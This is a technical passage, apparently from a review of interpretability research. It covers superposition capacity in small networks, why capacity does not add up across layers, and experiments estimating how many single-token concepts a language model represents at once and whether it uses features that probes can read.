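Shi and colleagues describe experiments on which solutions training finds. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture.

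Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and changed the training objective. The network handled half the features and dropped the others when trained on squared errors, but handled all of them about equally well, with weakened output values, when trained on fourth powers of the errors. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Borobia and colleagues found a similar advantage of fourth powers for linear readout, so the number of features a network can handle depends on its training objective as well as its width.

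### Adding up layers

The capacities of vectors at different input positions can add up. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of trainable vectors, with 16 of them encoding 7,168 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B. The capacities of successive layers do not add up. Each layer computes its state from the previous one, so the two states together contain no more information than the earlier one alone. At each position, the next layer also receives only the current sum, not the separate states that led to it. If the vectors after layers 10 and 11 can each hold 65,536 bits, layer 12 still receives at most 65,536 bits from that position. Adding up the features at each layer would also count many of them more than once, because they persist from layer to layer, as in the dictionary entries above.

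Attention lets later positions read an earlier position's activation vector at every depth, so in a model with 32 layers they can read 32 successive versions of it. This can make more features easy to read, although all the versions depend on the same text.

A deeper transformer can compute more. A model with 32 layers has 32 times as many weights as a single layer of the same size, so it can specify more functions. It can therefore compute more features across all its layers than any one layer can make readable at once.

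### Concepts present at once

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) estimates how many concepts a model represents at once, and at which depths. It considers only concepts the model could express as a single token, and reports most results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer, researchers measured the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in the activation vector on the final layer at the same position and at later ones. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" at the same position or a later one. The researchers then rebuilt activation vectors from these directions, adding one at a time until another direction improved the reconstruction no more than a random one would.

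In the first third of the model, almost none of the directions were active by this measure. From about 38 to 92 per cent of depth, the median number of active directions was around 25. Together, these directions explained no more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing 25 of them takes at most about 330 bits.

Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate concepts, because one word can activate directions for related words. After reading only "shark", the model had active directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To count unrelated concepts, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which words ranked among the top 25 directions at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read ranked in the top 25 somewhere in the middle layers, but only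 one or two did at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category through its members. When the list changed to another category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

The method may find few such concepts in early layers because it works poorly there, but a separate experiment supports a real change at about 38 per cent of depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation vector shifted gradually as they changed the weights. From about 38 per cent of depth, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

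These numbers are much smaller than the total number of active features. Most sparse autoencoder features did not align with the word directions, and the unaligned ones were mainly for syntax and bookkeeping. So 25 cannot be used as k in the earlier formulas.

### Readable features and used features

A probe can succeed on a feature that no layer has computed. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 stores 28,000 features along random directions, with 50 active at once. A probe can detect whether two features are both active by adding their readings and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. The interference in this sum has a standard deviation of √(2 × 50/4,096) = 0.16. If only one of the two features is active, the sum is usually close to 1 and exceeds 1.5 about 0.07 per cent of the time. Such probes would work for most of the 392 million pairs of features, even if no component had computed any of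 the combinations.

Hänni and colleagues found a related effect in networks with suitable random weights, where a linear readout can already recover the AND of every pair of features. A successful probe for such a feature is therefore no evidence that the model relies on it, as Shi and colleagues note, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues carried out such interventions on prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model has to identify the spider. They computed a probe direction for each intermediate concept by averaging the activation vectors over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a part made up of 25 word directions, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder.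 They replaced one concept with another along each part and counted how often the answer changed to match.

| Part of the probe direction replaced | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Word directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's word directions held fixed | 6% |

Most of the probe direction therefore had little effect on the answer by itself. One reason may be that later MLPs respond up to about ten times as strongly to word directions as to random ones. The comparison somewhat favours the word directions, because Gurnee and colleagues chose them for their effect on the output. But replacing the intermediate concept worked earlier than replacing the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

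Whether a model uses a readable feature also depends on the task. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the direction for "Spanish" was active about equally often in four tasks. Gurnee and colleagues replaced this direction with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

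The model may still use "Spanish" in those two tasks. The replacement affected only the question, so the model could still read the language from the passage.

Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to nearly zero when applied across enough layers. The removal had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or judging whether sentences are grammatical.

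A model can also use information that this readout does not detect. When one model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, although its directions for numbers were almost never active. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, those directions became active, and changing them changed its answer. The same change did not affect where it broke the lines.
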